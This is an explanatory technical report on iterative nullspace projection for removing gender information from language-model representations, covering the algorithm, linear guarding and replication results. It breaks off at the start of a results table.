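# Iterative nullspace projection for removing gender signals from language models, and its effects on generated text

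## Gender signals in a language model's hidden states

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) removes a property, such as gender, from a language model's hidden states, the lists of numbers the model computes while it processes text. It trains a simple classifier to detect the property, deletes the direction that the classifier relied on, and repeats. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method and tested it mainly on gender bias. Other researchers have since applied it to models that generate text, where deleting a direction can change which words the model produces.

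In *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models*, Mahesh (2025) gives a typical example of gender bias in which a model describes a nurse as "kind and nurturing" and an engineer as "assertive and ambitious". A model that keeps using warm words for nurses and forceful ones for engineers is repeating a stereotype about women and men, even though each description is a compliment and doesn't mention gender. Mahesh did not measure this example, but cites a 2023 study by Wan and colleagues, which found that reference letters written by language models called women "warm" or "supportive" and framed men as "leaders" or "innovators".

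A large language model takes in text and gives every word or piece of a word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It learns to do this by repeatedly predicting the next word across a very large body of writing. To generate text, it picks a word according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the example "The professor said that he". If "he" often appears in that position in the training text, the model may come to associate professors only with male pronouns, even though nobody programmed it to.

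### Agentic and communal adjectives

Psychologists call the two groups of adjectives in Mahesh's example agentic and communal. Agentic words describe a person who pursues goals and takes charge, and communal words describe a person who looks after relationships. *Mapping gender stereotypes* divides agency into assertiveness and competence, and communion into warmth and morality. *Do Youth Dream of Gender Stereotypes?* credits the distinction between agency and communion to Bakan.

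Neither group of words is tied to a sex by definition. *The Multiple Dimensions of Gender Stereotypes* (Hentschel, Heilman and Peus, 2019) explains the association through social role theory. Women have done most of the caring work at home and have clustered in service jobs, men have clustered in competitive ones, and people infer from these roles what women and men are like. In the paper's study, 628 American raters described men, women or themselves, and their answers were less uniform than the theory suggests. Raters of both sexes still saw women as more communal. Male raters generally described women as less agentic than men. Female raters described women as less assertive than men, but as equally independent and equally competent as leaders.

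That matters for any method that counts words. Mahesh counts ten agentic trait words (ambitious, assertive, bold, confident, decisive, independent, self-reliant, competitive, adventurous and dominant) and ten communal ones (accommodating, caring, cooperative, empathetic, friendly, nurturing, supportive, compassionate, helpful and loyal). According to the survey, "assertive" carries a stereotype for raters of both sexes, while "independent" carries one mainly for male raters. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) instead uses a classifier to label each sentence agentic or communal, and measures bias as the share of agentic sentences in essays about men minus the share in essays about women.

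Such wording can affect how a model judges people. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six models scored job candidates from 1 to 10. Women scored 0.82 points lower when the job advert used agentic wording than when it used communal wording. Men scored about a quarter of a point lower, which was not statistically significant. The wording models use does not always differ by gender, though. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) compared agentic and communal word counts in German résumés from language models and found no broad difference between men's and women's.

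### Vectors, hidden states and the next word

A language model represents a word as a vector, an ordered list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow from a fixed starting point. Training sets the numbers so that words with similar uses have arrows that end close together. Older systems give each word one fixed vector, called its word vector. A modern language model starts from such vectors, and each layer then computes a new vector, called a hidden state, for each position in the text, taking the earlier words into account. The word "nurse" has a single word vector, but its hidden state after "the hospital hired a" differs from its hidden state after "the diver spotted a", where it may be the first word of "nurse shark".

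Two-dimensional vectors are enough to illustrate the relevant operations. In this invented example, the first number of each vector is how far east a word lies, the second is how far north, and the east–west axis tracks gender. "Nurse" is at (−3, 4), on the same side as "she", and "surgeon" is at (2, 5), on the same side as "he". The gender direction is the vector of length one that points east, (1, 0).

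One calculates the dot product of two vectors by multiplying their matching numbers and adding the results. For "nurse" and the gender direction it is (−3 × 1) + (4 × 0) = −3, which is how far the word lies along that direction. Two vectors are orthogonal, or at right angles, when their dot product is zero, as with due north and due east. The projection of "nurse" onto the gender direction is the part of its vector that lies along that direction, (−3, 0). Subtracting this projection leaves (0, 4), and doing the same for "surgeon" leaves (0, 5). Neither word now has any component along the gender direction, but the two still differ in their second number.

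Real vectors work the same way with hundreds or thousands of numbers. In the small model of Calvin University's *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model*, a hidden state has 768 numbers. The last layer holds 50,257 output vectors of the same size, one for each vocabulary entry. The model takes the dot product of the hidden state with each output vector, and the result is that word's logit, its raw score. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

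$$p(w) = \frac{e^{\,h \cdot u_w}}{\sum_v e^{\,h \cdot u_v}}$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $u_w$ is the output vector of the word $w$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A word whose logit is one point higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely to come next.

The same probabilities give perplexity, the usual measure of fluency. Minneker (2026), in *Vector Semantics and Embeddings*, explains it as how surprising a text is, given the model's predictions. It equals $e$ raised to the negative average of the natural logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the words in the text. If every word had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10; at one in a hundred, it is 100. Lower perplexity means that a text is more predictable, but not necessarily better, since a dull sentence can have very low perplexity.

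### Reading gender along a direction

A linear classifier is one of the simplest tools for sorting vectors. It computes the dot product of each input vector with a single vector of weights, then outputs "female" if the result is above a threshold and "male" if it is below. In two dimensions, this amounts to drawing a straight line between the two groups. If the classifier succeeds, gender can be read from the hidden states along the direction of the weight vector.

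Researchers read other properties in the same way. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, averaged a model's hidden states over sentences in which a user claims expertise and subtracted the average over sentences from self-described novices. They treated the difference as an expertise direction and projected new hidden states onto it to get an expertise score. The score rose when users mentioned a relevant profession. Fuentes and Mueller report that it also shifted with a user's stated gender or race, while the reading level of the model's answers barely changed, so a model's hidden states can hold an association that its text does not show. The evidence is weaker for gender than for other traits, because the caption to their chart of the career questions reports no significant differences between men and women.

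Linear classifiers can easily detect gender in a model's hidden states when the text contains explicit gender markers. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) trained such classifiers on six models: four sizes of GPT-2, plus BERT and Qwen2.5-7B. They scored the classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random example from one group above a random example from the other, where 0.5 is chance. On pairs of sentences that differed only in a marker such as "man" or "woman", the AUC was 1.000 for every model. It fell to between 0.67 and 0.72 when 70% of the sentences used neutral wording such as "person". Most of that drop occurred because Hai and Li gave the neutral sentences random labels, which by their formula limits the best possible AUC to about 0.755. A low AUC can therefore reflect a lack of gender information in the test sentences, so it is weaker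 evidence about the model than it seems.

Text can also carry gender associations without a name or a pronoun. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) rewrote real requests for emails and job applications to include hedges, tag questions and other habits that sociolinguists associate with women. Models tended to answer these requests in plainer language, but adding a man's or woman's name at the end of a request had no such effect.

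### Deleting the direction

The idea of removing gender by deleting a direction is older than today's language models. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied word vectors of 300 numbers each, trained on Google News articles. Subtracting one vector from another solved analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen", and the same arithmetic produced the pairing in the paper's title. When they ordered occupations along the difference between "she" and "he", homemaker, nurse and receptionist were at the "she" end, and maestro, captain and architect were at the "he" end. The ordering agreed moderately well with American crowd workers' ratings of gender stereotypes, with a rank correlation of 0.51.

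A single pair of words makes an unreliable ruler, because "man" can also be a verb or an exclamation. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore took ten pairs (she and he, mother and father, Mary and John, and so on), computed the difference within each pair, and kept the one direction that accounted for most of the variation among the ten. With $g$ as that gender direction, scaled to length one, they replaced the vector $w$ of every gender-neutral word by

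$$w - (w \cdot g)\,g$$

and rescaled the result to length one. This is the subtraction of the shadow from the paper example. "Queen" and "father", which have a gender by definition, kept theirs. After a further step that evened out pairs such as "he" and "she", "nurse" lay equally far from both, and the vectors remained useful for standard tasks such as solving analogies.

Bolukbasi and colleagues had also noticed what they called indirect bias, where neutral words lie close together partly because of gender, as when "receptionist" is nearer to "softball" than to "football". In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested how much of this survived the deletion. They picked the 500 words with the strongest female association before the deletion and the 500 with the strongest male association, then used a standard clustering algorithm to split the edited vectors into two groups without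 gender labels. The groups matched the original associations for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the deletion. A non-linear classifier, which can draw curved boundaries, trained on 1,000 words predicted the associations of 4,000 others with 88.88% accuracy, compared with 98.25% before.

Deleting one direction out of 300 barely changes most distances between words, which is enough to explain the result. "Nurse" was farther from the explicitly female words but still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg got similar figures (85.6% for the clusters, 96.53% for the classifier) on vectors that Zhao and colleagues had trained from the start to concentrate gender in one removable number.

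Gonen and Goldberg concluded that these methods mostly hide the bias. They showed that gender can still be recovered from the word vectors, but it is harder to tell how much of what remains is bias. Nurses and caregivers do similar work, so good word vectors should keep the two words close. Bolukbasi and colleagues had made this point about "mathematician" and "geometry", which both lean male but are also related in meaning. An edit that broke up every such cluster would remove these similarities in meaning along with the stereotype.

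Ravfogel and colleagues, including Gonen and Goldberg, developed INLP in response to the failure that Gonen and Goldberg had documented. They blamed the earlier method's reliance on a few directions chosen by intuition; in their own experiments, gender took up dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions. INLP learns directions from data and keeps removing them until the vectors are linearly guarded, meaning that no linear classifier can predict gender from them better than by guessing the majority class.

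Removing linear gender signals can leave other gender information in the hidden states. Levy, Goldman and Tsarfaty (2023), in *Is Probing All You Need?*, applied RLACE, a later method that also targets linear signals, to hidden states from BERT and repeated two of the older tests. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 99.95% to 48.7%, no better than chance, but the correlation between a word's original gender association and that of its neighbours fell only from 0.638 to 0.601.

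INLP is meant to produce vectors from which no linear classifier can predict gender, while changing them as little as possible in other ways. The worry about generated text, which Mahesh calls over-correction, is that the directions INLP removes also carry the ordinary meaning of words such as "nurturing" and "assertive", so a model might stop applying either word to anyone.

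## How iterative nullspace projection works

INLP takes a set of vectors, which can be word vectors or hidden states, and a gender label for each vector. It outputs a single square matrix $P$. Multiplying a vector by $P$ removes its components along every direction that INLP found. INLP does not change the language model's weights.

### The algorithm

For a property with two classes, such as male and female, the procedure of Ravfogel and colleagues has five steps:

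1. Train a linear classifier to predict the labels from the vectors.
2. Divide the classifier's weight vector by its own length, which gives a direction $w$ of length one.
3. Build the matrix $P_w = I - ww^T$ and multiply every vector by it.
4. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors and repeat steps 2 and 3, until a stopping rule ends the loop.
5. Multiply the matrices from all the rounds together: $P = P_{w_n} \cdots P_{w_2} P_{w_1}$.

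In step 3, $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and $ww^T$ is the grid whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the $i$th number of $w$ times the $j$th. Multiplying a vector $x$ by $P_w$ gives

$$P_w x = x - (x \cdot w)\,w,$$

which is the same subtraction that Bolukbasi and colleagues used.

After the projection, the dot product of $w$ with every vector is zero, so that round's classifier gives all the vectors the same score and can no longer tell them apart. The vectors whose dot product with $w$ is zero make up the classifier's nullspace, which gives the method its name. In two dimensions the nullspace is a line at right angles to $w$, and in three it is a plane. For hidden states of 768 numbers, it has 767 dimensions. Each round with a two-class property removes one dimension, so vectors that originally spanned $r$ dimensions still span at least $r - n$ after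 $n$ rounds.

The original INLP algorithm takes the number of rounds as an input. A natural alternative is to stop when a new classifier does no better than guessing the majority class. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) uses this rule in an application unrelated to gender, where each vector holds one test item's scores across saved versions of a language model and the label indicates whether the prompt was harmful. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) describes INLP as allowing either a fixed number of rounds or an accuracy threshold.

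### An example in three dimensions

If the vector is $x = (2, 1, 3)$ and the first classifier's direction is $w_1 = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, their dot product is $1.2 + 0.8 + 0 = 2$. Subtracting $2w_1 = (1.2, 1.6, 0)$ from $x$ leaves $(0.8, -0.6, 3)$.

A second classifier, trained on the vectors with their $w_1$ components removed, has the direction $w_2 = (0.48, -0.36, 0.8)$. Its dot product with the new vector is $0.384 + 0.216 + 2.4 = 3$. Subtracting $3w_2 = (1.44, -1.08, 2.4)$ leaves $(-0.64, 0.48, 0.6)$.

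| Stage | Component deleted | Vector | Squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | (2, 1, 3) | 14 |
| After round 1 | 2 | (0.8, −0.6, 3) | 10 |
| After round 2 | 3 | (−0.64, 0.48, 0.6) | 1 |

Each deletion lowers the vector's squared length by the square of the deleted component, so the first round lowers it by 4 and the second by 9. A later round can remove more than the first because training picks each direction for how well it separates the labels, which has no fixed relation to how much of a given vector lies along it. Even if the second classifier is much less accurate than the first, deleting its direction can remove most of the vector.

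A third round would leave nothing, because the vector has only three dimensions. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that, in general, a vector gets shorter with every round that adds a new direction in which it has some component, and that enough rounds can reduce it to zero. Lost length is only a rough measure of lost information, though. If every vector in the set had a component of exactly 3 along $w_2$, deleting that component would shorten every vector but remove nothing that distinguishes one from another.

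### Linear guarding

The goal of the loop is a set of linearly guarded vectors. Ravfogel and colleagues define guarding relative to a family of classifiers $\mathcal{H}$. Let $x_1, \dots, x_m$ be the vectors and $z_1, \dots, z_m$ their labels. The vectors are guarded if no classifier $c$ in the family is right more often than a rule that always names the most common label:

$$\max_{c \in \mathcal{H}} \frac{1}{m}\,\#\{i : c(x_i) = z_i\} \;\le\; \max_{j} \frac{1}{m}\,\#\{i : z_i = j\}$$

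The symbol # stands for the number of items in a set. If 60% of the labels are "male", the right-hand side is 0.6. The vectors are linearly guarded when the inequality holds for every linear classifier. A guarding function is any function whose outputs are guarded, and INLP looks for one of the form $g(x) = Px$.

The definition applies only to one set of vectors and one family of classifiers. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that guarding on the data used to compute the edit does not automatically carry over to new data, and that non-linear predictors may still recover the property. A subset of a guarded dataset may also not be guarded. Ravfogel and colleagues give the example of a guarded collection of biographies in which a classifier trained on the nurses alone could still detect gender.

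Gender information can also leak through the predictions another model makes from the guarded vectors. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) studies log-linear models, which turn dot products into probabilities with a softmax, as the last layer of a language model does. Even when no log-linear model can recover gender directly from the vectors, one that chooses among many classes can leak a substantial amount of gender information through its predictions. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of words, so guarding its hidden states does not guarantee that its word probabilities are free of gender information.

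*LEACE* (2023), which introduces a rival to INLP, defines linear guarding in terms of loss, the penalty that a classifier is trained to minimise. Vectors are linearly guarded if no linear predictor achieves a lower average loss than a constant prediction, for any convex loss (one whose graph curves upwards or is straight). *LEACE* proves that this happens exactly when all the classes have the same mean vector. Equal means are sufficient because a linear predictor's average score over a class equals its score for the class mean, and the average convex loss over the class is at least as large as the loss at that average score. If the class means are equal, no linear predictor can do better than giving every example the score of the common mean, which is a constant prediction.

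The two definitions are similar but can disagree. Suppose the women's vectors have the values −1, −1, −1 and 3 along some direction, and the men's have 1, 1, 1 and −3. Both means are zero, so the vectors are guarded under the loss-based definition. But a classifier with its threshold at zero is right for six of the eight people, while majority guessing is right for only four. The reverse can happen when one class is rare, because the means may differ without any classifier beating majority guessing. In this report's account of INLP, "linearly guarded" refers to the accuracy-based definition, but the condition on means is easier to work with and explains why INLP has to iterate.

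### Why one round is rarely enough

By the condition on means, deleting a single direction guards a two-class property only if that direction joins the two class means. Deleting any other direction leaves part of the gap between the means. A trained classifier usually has a different direction, because the direction that best predicts gender is generally not the best one to delete.

Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) construct a simple case in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*. In it, the sign of a quantity $S$ determines the gender label, and $N$ is random noise unrelated to gender. Both follow the standard bell curve. Each vector has two coordinates, $S + aN$ and $N$, where the constant $a$ sets how much noise enters the first coordinate.

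With $a = 1$, the vectors are $(S + N,\; N)$. The classifier can recover $S$ perfectly by subtracting the second coordinate from the first, so its direction is $(1, -1)$. Deleting that direction leaves only the component along $(1, 1)$, which is proportional to $S + 2N$. This component still depends on $S$, so a new classifier can predict the label about 65% of the time. A second round deletes $(1, 1)$ too, leaving only the zero vector.

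Deleting $(1, 0)$ first would have left only $N$, which contains no gender information. The classifier gave weight to the second coordinate because subtracting it cancelled the noise in the first. This predicts gender well, but the first deletion then removes some harmless noise and leaves some gender information behind.

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) prove the same point for linear regression in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*. Let the rows of $X$ be the vectors and $y$ the list of labels, coded as numbers. The best predictor has the direction $(X^TX)^{-1}X^Ty$, while the best direction to delete is $X^Ty$. The extra factor $(X^TX)^{-1}$ corrects for how the coordinates vary together, as subtracting $N$ did in the example. The two directions are the same if, for instance, the coordinates are uncorrelated and equally spread out.

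Support vector machines (SVMs), the classifiers mostly used in the original INLP experiments, have an additional problem. An SVM looks for the boundary with the widest gap, or margin, between the two classes. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) explain in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* that when a straight boundary can separate the classes, it depends only on the outer points of each class, so points in the interior could move without changing it. If most of the women's vectors lie towards one end of their region and most of the men's lie towards the other end of theirs, deleting the SVM's direction can leave the two groups easy to tell apart.

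INLP handles all of these cases by training a new classifier after each deletion. Each new classifier is trained only on the information that remains, so it has to find a different direction. However, the loop may delete more directions than necessary.

### Why the directions are at right angles

In the three-dimensional example, $w_1 \cdot w_2 = 0.288 - 0.288 + 0 = 0$, so the two directions are orthogonal. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that this holds in general when the loss is convex, the classifier's weights start at zero, and the classifier is trained by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights a little after each example.

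For a linear classifier, every such adjustment is a multiple of the input vector, so weights that start at zero are always a sum of multiples of the input vectors. In the second round, all the inputs lie in the nullspace of $w_1$. Sums and multiples of vectors in a nullspace stay in it, so $w_2$ lies there too, and $w_1 \cdot w_2 = 0$. The same argument applies to every later round. Starting at zero matters because the training data have no component along $w_1$, so the adjustments would never remove such a component from the initial weights.

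Three useful facts follow. Multiplying out the matrices for two rounds gives

$$P_{w_2}P_{w_1} = I - w_1w_1^T - w_2w_2^T + w_2(w_2 \cdot w_1)w_1^T,$$

and the last term disappears because $w_2 \cdot w_1 = 0$. What remains is the same in either order, so the order of the deletions doesn't matter. In the example, deleting $w_2$ first gives $(0.56, 2.08, 0.6)$, and deleting $w_1$ from that gives $(-0.64, 0.48, 0.6)$ as before.

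The product is also a projection, which means that applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. Since the two projections can be applied in either order, $P_{w_2}P_{w_1}P_{w_2}P_{w_1}$ equals $P_{w_2}P_{w_2}P_{w_1}P_{w_1}$, which reduces to $P_{w_2}P_{w_1}$ because repeating either projection changes nothing.

$P$ projects onto the intersection of the nullspaces, which is the set of vectors whose dot product with every classifier's weight vector is zero. $P$ removes a vector's components along $w_1$ and $w_2$, so the result lies in both nullspaces. A vector already in both has no such components, so $P$ doesn't change it.

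Real training does not always meet these conditions, and small errors can ruin the result. Take $w_1 = (1, 0)$ and $w_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, which are not orthogonal. The only vector in both nullspaces is zero, so a correct projection would delete everything. But deleting $w_1$ and then $w_2$ from $(0, 1)$ gives $(-0.48, 0.36)$, which has a component along $w_1$ again. Rounding errors cause a milder form of this problem when a computer multiplies dozens of matrices.

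For this reason, the working version of INLP does not multiply the matrices. It stores the row-space projection of each round, $R_i = w_iw_i^T$, which keeps only the part of a vector along $w_i$. It then relies on an identity that Ravfogel and colleagues take from Ben-Israel, where $N(\cdot)$ stands for the nullspace:

$$N(w_1) \cap \dots \cap N(w_n) = N(R_1 + \dots + R_n)$$

The identity is easy to check. If the sum of the $R_i$ sends $x$ to zero, then $x^T(R_1 + \dots + R_n)x = (x \cdot w_1)^2 + \dots + (x \cdot w_n)^2$ is also zero. A sum of squares is zero only if every term is zero, so $x$ is in all the nullspaces. Conversely, if $x$ is in all the nullspaces, each $R_i$ sends it to zero, and so does their sum.

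After each round, the program adds the new $R_i$ to the sum, computes the projection onto the nullspace of the total, and applies it to the original vectors rather than to the last round's output. This keeps errors from building up. The final matrix is a valid projection onto the intersection of the nullspaces even when the directions are not exactly orthogonal.

### What happens to distances

Deleting everything would also guard gender, so a useful method needs some limit on the damage. Ravfogel and colleagues offer one in terms of distance. Let $d$ be the distance between two vectors $x$ and $x'$ before one round of INLP, and $d_P$ the distance after it. Then

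$$0 \le d - d_P \le |x \cdot w - x' \cdot w|.$$

The proof uses only the Pythagorean theorem. The projection removes the part of $x - x'$ that lies along $w$ and keeps the part at right angles to $w$. The original distance is therefore the hypotenuse of a right triangle whose other two sides are $|x \cdot w - x' \cdot w|$ and $d_P$, so it is at least as long as either side and at most as long as their sum.

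In the earlier two-dimensional example, "nurse" was at (−3, 4) and "surgeon" at (2, 5), and gender was the east–west direction. The distance between them is $\sqrt{26}$, or about 5.1, and it falls to 1 after the deletion. The change of 4.1 is within the bound of 5. The distance between two words with the same east–west position would not change.

The bound applies to one round. Over several rounds with orthogonal directions, the squared distance falls by the sum of the squared differences along those directions.

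The inequality limits how far vectors can move relative to each other, but it holds for any direction of length one, whatever that direction encodes. The direction could be random, or could separate "nurturing" from "assertive". The inequality therefore doesn't by itself support Ravfogel and colleagues' interpretation that INLP affects only the parts of the vectors that encode the protected property. That interpretation also requires assuming that the classifier's direction contains gender and nothing else.

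Kumar and colleagues give a reason to doubt that assumption. They consider vectors in which some coordinates hold only gender, others hold only profession, and the gender coordinates are enough to predict gender perfectly. Even under these ideal conditions, a classifier trained for the widest margin will also use profession if profession happens to separate the genders among the training examples closest to the boundary. Tilting the boundary slightly towards profession then widens the margin, although it doesn't improve accuracy.

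In an invented example, the first coordinate of each vector represents gender and the second represents profession. Two people with the same profession and different genders are at (2, 1) and (−2, 1). A classifier that used only the gender coordinate would have the direction (1, 0), and removing that direction would move both people to (0, 1). If the classifier also uses the profession coordinate and has the direction (0.8, 0.6), removing that direction moves them to (0.24, −0.32) and (−1.2, 1.6). Their profession coordinates, which were equal, now have opposite signs. The distance between them shrinks from 4 to 2.4, which is within the bound of 3.2.

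After the edit, anything downstream that uses only the second coordinate treats the two people differently, although it treated them alike before. Kumar and colleagues prove that later rounds of INLP cannot undo this mixing. The amount of mixing in practice depends on how strongly gender correlates with the other features in the training data.

Ravfogel and colleagues chose an orthogonal projection because it moves each vector to the nearest point in the nullspace. However, *LEACE* shows that guarding doesn't require the edited vectors to lie in that nullspace, and that a non-orthogonal projection can often achieve it with a smaller average change. For the vectors $(S + N,\; N)$, deleting the first coordinate changes them by $S + N$, which has an average square of 2. Subtracting only $S$ from that coordinate leaves $(N, N)$, which is equally free of gender, and the average squared change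 is 1.

### Choices that alter the result

Two people can run INLP on the same vectors and get different matrices, because the algorithm leaves several decisions to the user.

The labels matter most because they define what counts as gender. For word vectors, Ravfogel and colleagues labelled words by their position along the difference between "he" and "she". From a vocabulary of 150,000, they took the 7,500 most male-leaning words, the 7,500 most female-leaning words and 7,500 neutral ones. This starts from much the same direction as the older method, but uses it only to sort the words, then removes whatever other directions predict the sorting. For biographies, the labels recorded the gender of the person described. A classifier trained on those labels can pick up any difference between the men's and women's biographies, including their occupations. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020)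 urge users of the INLP code repository, *nullspace projection*, not to call the resulting vectors gender-neutral, because the process followed one fairly simple definition of gender association.

The choice of training examples can change the outcome even when the labels stay the same. Ravfogel and colleagues trained each round's classifier on biographies from a single, randomly chosen profession. This makes gender harder for a linear classifier to predict from the vectors, both within each profession, such as nursing, and overall. It also makes it harder for each round's classifier to use profession as a substitute for gender, since everyone in its training set has the same job.

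INLP can remove more dimensions per round when there are more classes, because a classifier for $k$ classes can have $k$ weight vectors and INLP deletes all of them. The word-vector experiment had three classes and ran for 35 rounds, so it could have removed up to 105 of the 300 dimensions. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues used INLP to remove 41 types of grammatical relation from hidden states, which resulted in 779 projections.

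An SVM, a logistic classifier and a least-squares predictor can find different directions in the same data because they use different losses. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* proves that INLP finds the best set of directions for one family of losses, where the best direction for prediction is also the best one to delete. This family includes partial least squares, which finds the direction with the largest covariance with the labels. The proof does not extend to the SVMs and logistic classifiers that INLP normally uses.

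Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, also changes the classifier's direction. For least squares with a penalty of strength $\lambda$, the direction in the case of $(S + N,\; N)$ is $(1 + \lambda,\; -1)$. With no penalty this is $(1, -1)$, as before. With $\lambda = 9$ it is $(10, -1)$, which is close to the ideal direction, $(1, 0)$. A strong penalty makes the first deletion more effective, but Jin and colleagues prove that INLP needs more than one round in this case with any finite penalty.

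The penalty also depends on the coordinates' units, as does whether two directions are at right angles. In simulations of a similar procedure, Jin and colleagues found that the loop stopped after one round in all 20 runs when the coordinates were unmixed. At each of five mixing strengths, it took at least two rounds in all 20 runs, although the vectors contained the same information. The number of rounds is therefore a poor measure of how many directions gender occupies.

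Many users fix the number of rounds in advance. For the biographies, Ravfogel and colleagues trained 100 classifiers on word counts, 150 on summed word vectors and 300 on hidden states from BERT. They admit that such numbers are somewhat arbitrary and suggest adjusting them to balance bias against accuracy on the main task, since more rounds reduce both. The number needed also depends partly on chance. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated an earlier INLP experiment, they needed more projections than the original researchers had.

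$P$ removes dimensions that the next layer may have used for other purposes, so after the projection Ravfogel and colleagues freeze the rest of the network and retrain its final linear layer on the projected vectors. The instructions for their BERT matrix require this retraining.

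## How much gender information the projection removes

Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP in 2020 on word vectors and on short biographies. Linear classifiers could no longer detect gender in the projected word vectors, but a small neural network could. Later researchers repeated both experiments, often with weaker results. Some have built methods that also remove the non-linear signals, but these methods usually lose more of the meaning.

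### Word vectors

The word vectors came from GloVe, a widely used set with 300 numbers per word. Ravfogel and colleagues held back 30% of their male-leaning, female-leaning and neutral words for testing. Before the projection, a linear classifier separated the male-leaning from the female-leaning words with 100% accuracy, as expected, because the labels came from each word's position along the direction between "he" and "she". After the projection, the accuracy was 49.3%, which is chance level for two groups of equal size.

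INLP deletes many more directions than the older method of Bolukbasi and colleagues, so its better results might have come only from deleting more. To check, Ravfogel and colleagues compared ten rounds of INLP with deleting ten hand-picked directions, each the difference between a pair of words such as "woman" and "man". A new linear classifier was right 54.4% of the time after INLP and 80.7% of the time after the hand-picked directions were deleted. If the INLP classifiers had three classes here too, each round could have deleted up to three directions, so the comparison may overstate INLP's advantage somewhat.

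They also repeated Gonen and Goldberg's clustering test, using a score called the V-measure to measure how well the two clusters matched gender. The score fell from 100% to 0.31%, where zero means that a word's cluster gives no information about its gender.

Ravfogel and colleagues also ran the Word Embedding Association Test, which measures whether men's names lie closer to one set of words, such as career words, and women's names closer to another, such as family words. After the projection, they found no statistically significant association between gender and career versus family words (p = 0.855), mathematics versus art words (p = 0.302), or science versus art words (p = 0.761).

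Two other results were less favourable. A neural network with one hidden layer still recovered gender from the projected vectors with 85.0% accuracy. Professions also still tended to be near words that had originally shared their gender lean. For each profession, Ravfogel and colleagues computed the percentage of its 100 nearest neighbours that had originally leaned towards one gender, then correlated these percentages with the professions' own original leans. The correlation was 0.852 before the projection and 0.734 after it.

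That remaining correlation is partly harmless. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that "chemist" may still count as male-leaning because it lies near other scientific professions that leaned male before the projection.

Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, repeated these tests on the same training and test words. Their linear result was similar, at 55.0%. Ravfogel and colleagues had reported in a footnote to the 2020 paper that an SVM able to draw curved boundaries did no better than chance after INLP, but a classifier of the same type reached 94.4% in the repeat. The neural network's 85.0% had already shown that gender information remained in the vectors, so the chance-level result reflects that classifier more than the vectors.

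Iskander and colleagues also got different results on the association tests. INLP reduced all three associations by about a third, but they remained statistically significant, with p-values between 0.007 and 0.016. The 2020 finding that these associations had vanished is therefore not robust, though INLP weakened them in both papers.

### Damage to other meanings

Ravfogel and colleagues also checked whether the projection damaged information other than gender. They drew 40 random words and listed the three nearest neighbours of each before and after the projection. Most lists barely changed. The neighbours of "lawyers" were still "attorneys", "lawyer" and "attorney", and for "seaside", "seafront" replaced "picturesque".

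For a broader check, Ravfogel and colleagues used SimLex-999, a list of word pairs that people have rated for similarity. After the projection, the correlation between those ratings and the vectors' similarity rose from 0.373 to 0.489. It also rose on three other tests, by between 0.044 and about 0.1. They found this surprising, since a projection can only lose information. They suggested that many words have a large gender component that people ignore when judging similarity, but did not test the idea.

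When Iskander and colleagues repeated the experiment, the SimLex-999 correlation fell from 0.400 to 0.389 instead of improving. They used a different correlation coefficient, which may partly explain the different result. Neither experiment showed serious damage to word similarity on average.

The projection disrupted the nearest neighbours of first names more than those of the random words. Before the projection, the nearest neighbours of "Robert" were "Richard", "William" and "James". Afterwards, the nearest was "Pattinson", an actor's surname. The neighbours of "Emma" changed from "Emily", "Lucy" and "Sarah" to "Grint", "Frain" and "Watson", and those of "Sophia" changed from "Anna", "Lydia" and "Julia" to "Hagia", "Antipolis" and "Topkapi", which all relate to places.

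Ravfogel and colleagues describe this as a tendency to move towards surnames and places, which have no gender. But Robert and Richard are also both common English first names, and the projection weakened this similarity along with the gender signal.

The random sample could not have revealed much of this kind of damage. Most random words have only a small gender component, and by the distance bound, deleting a direction hardly changes the distance between two words with similar components along it. None of the 40 words was among the agentic or communal adjectives that Mahesh later counted. The first names may be a better guide than "seaside" to how the projection affects a word such as "nurturing", which has both a gender association and an ordinary meaning.

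### Biographies

The biography experiment tested whether the projection makes a classifier's decisions fairer. The classifier predicted a person's profession from a short biography. The experiment used 393,423 web biographies from a collection that De-Arteaga and colleagues published in 2019, each labeled with the person's gender and one of 28 professions.

Ravfogel and colleagues measured bias by the gap in true positive rates. A profession's true positive rate is the share of its members whom the classifier assigns to it correctly. If a classifier recognises 90% of the female nurses and 70% of the male nurses, the gap for nurses is 0.20. To get one figure for all 28 professions, they squared each gap, averaged the squares and took the root:

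$$\text{gap} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{28}\sum_{y}\left(\text{TPR}_{\text{women},y} - \text{TPR}_{\text{men},y}\right)^2}$$

They repeated the experiment with three ways of turning a biography into a vector.

| Input to the classifier | Gap before INLP | Gap after | Profession accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
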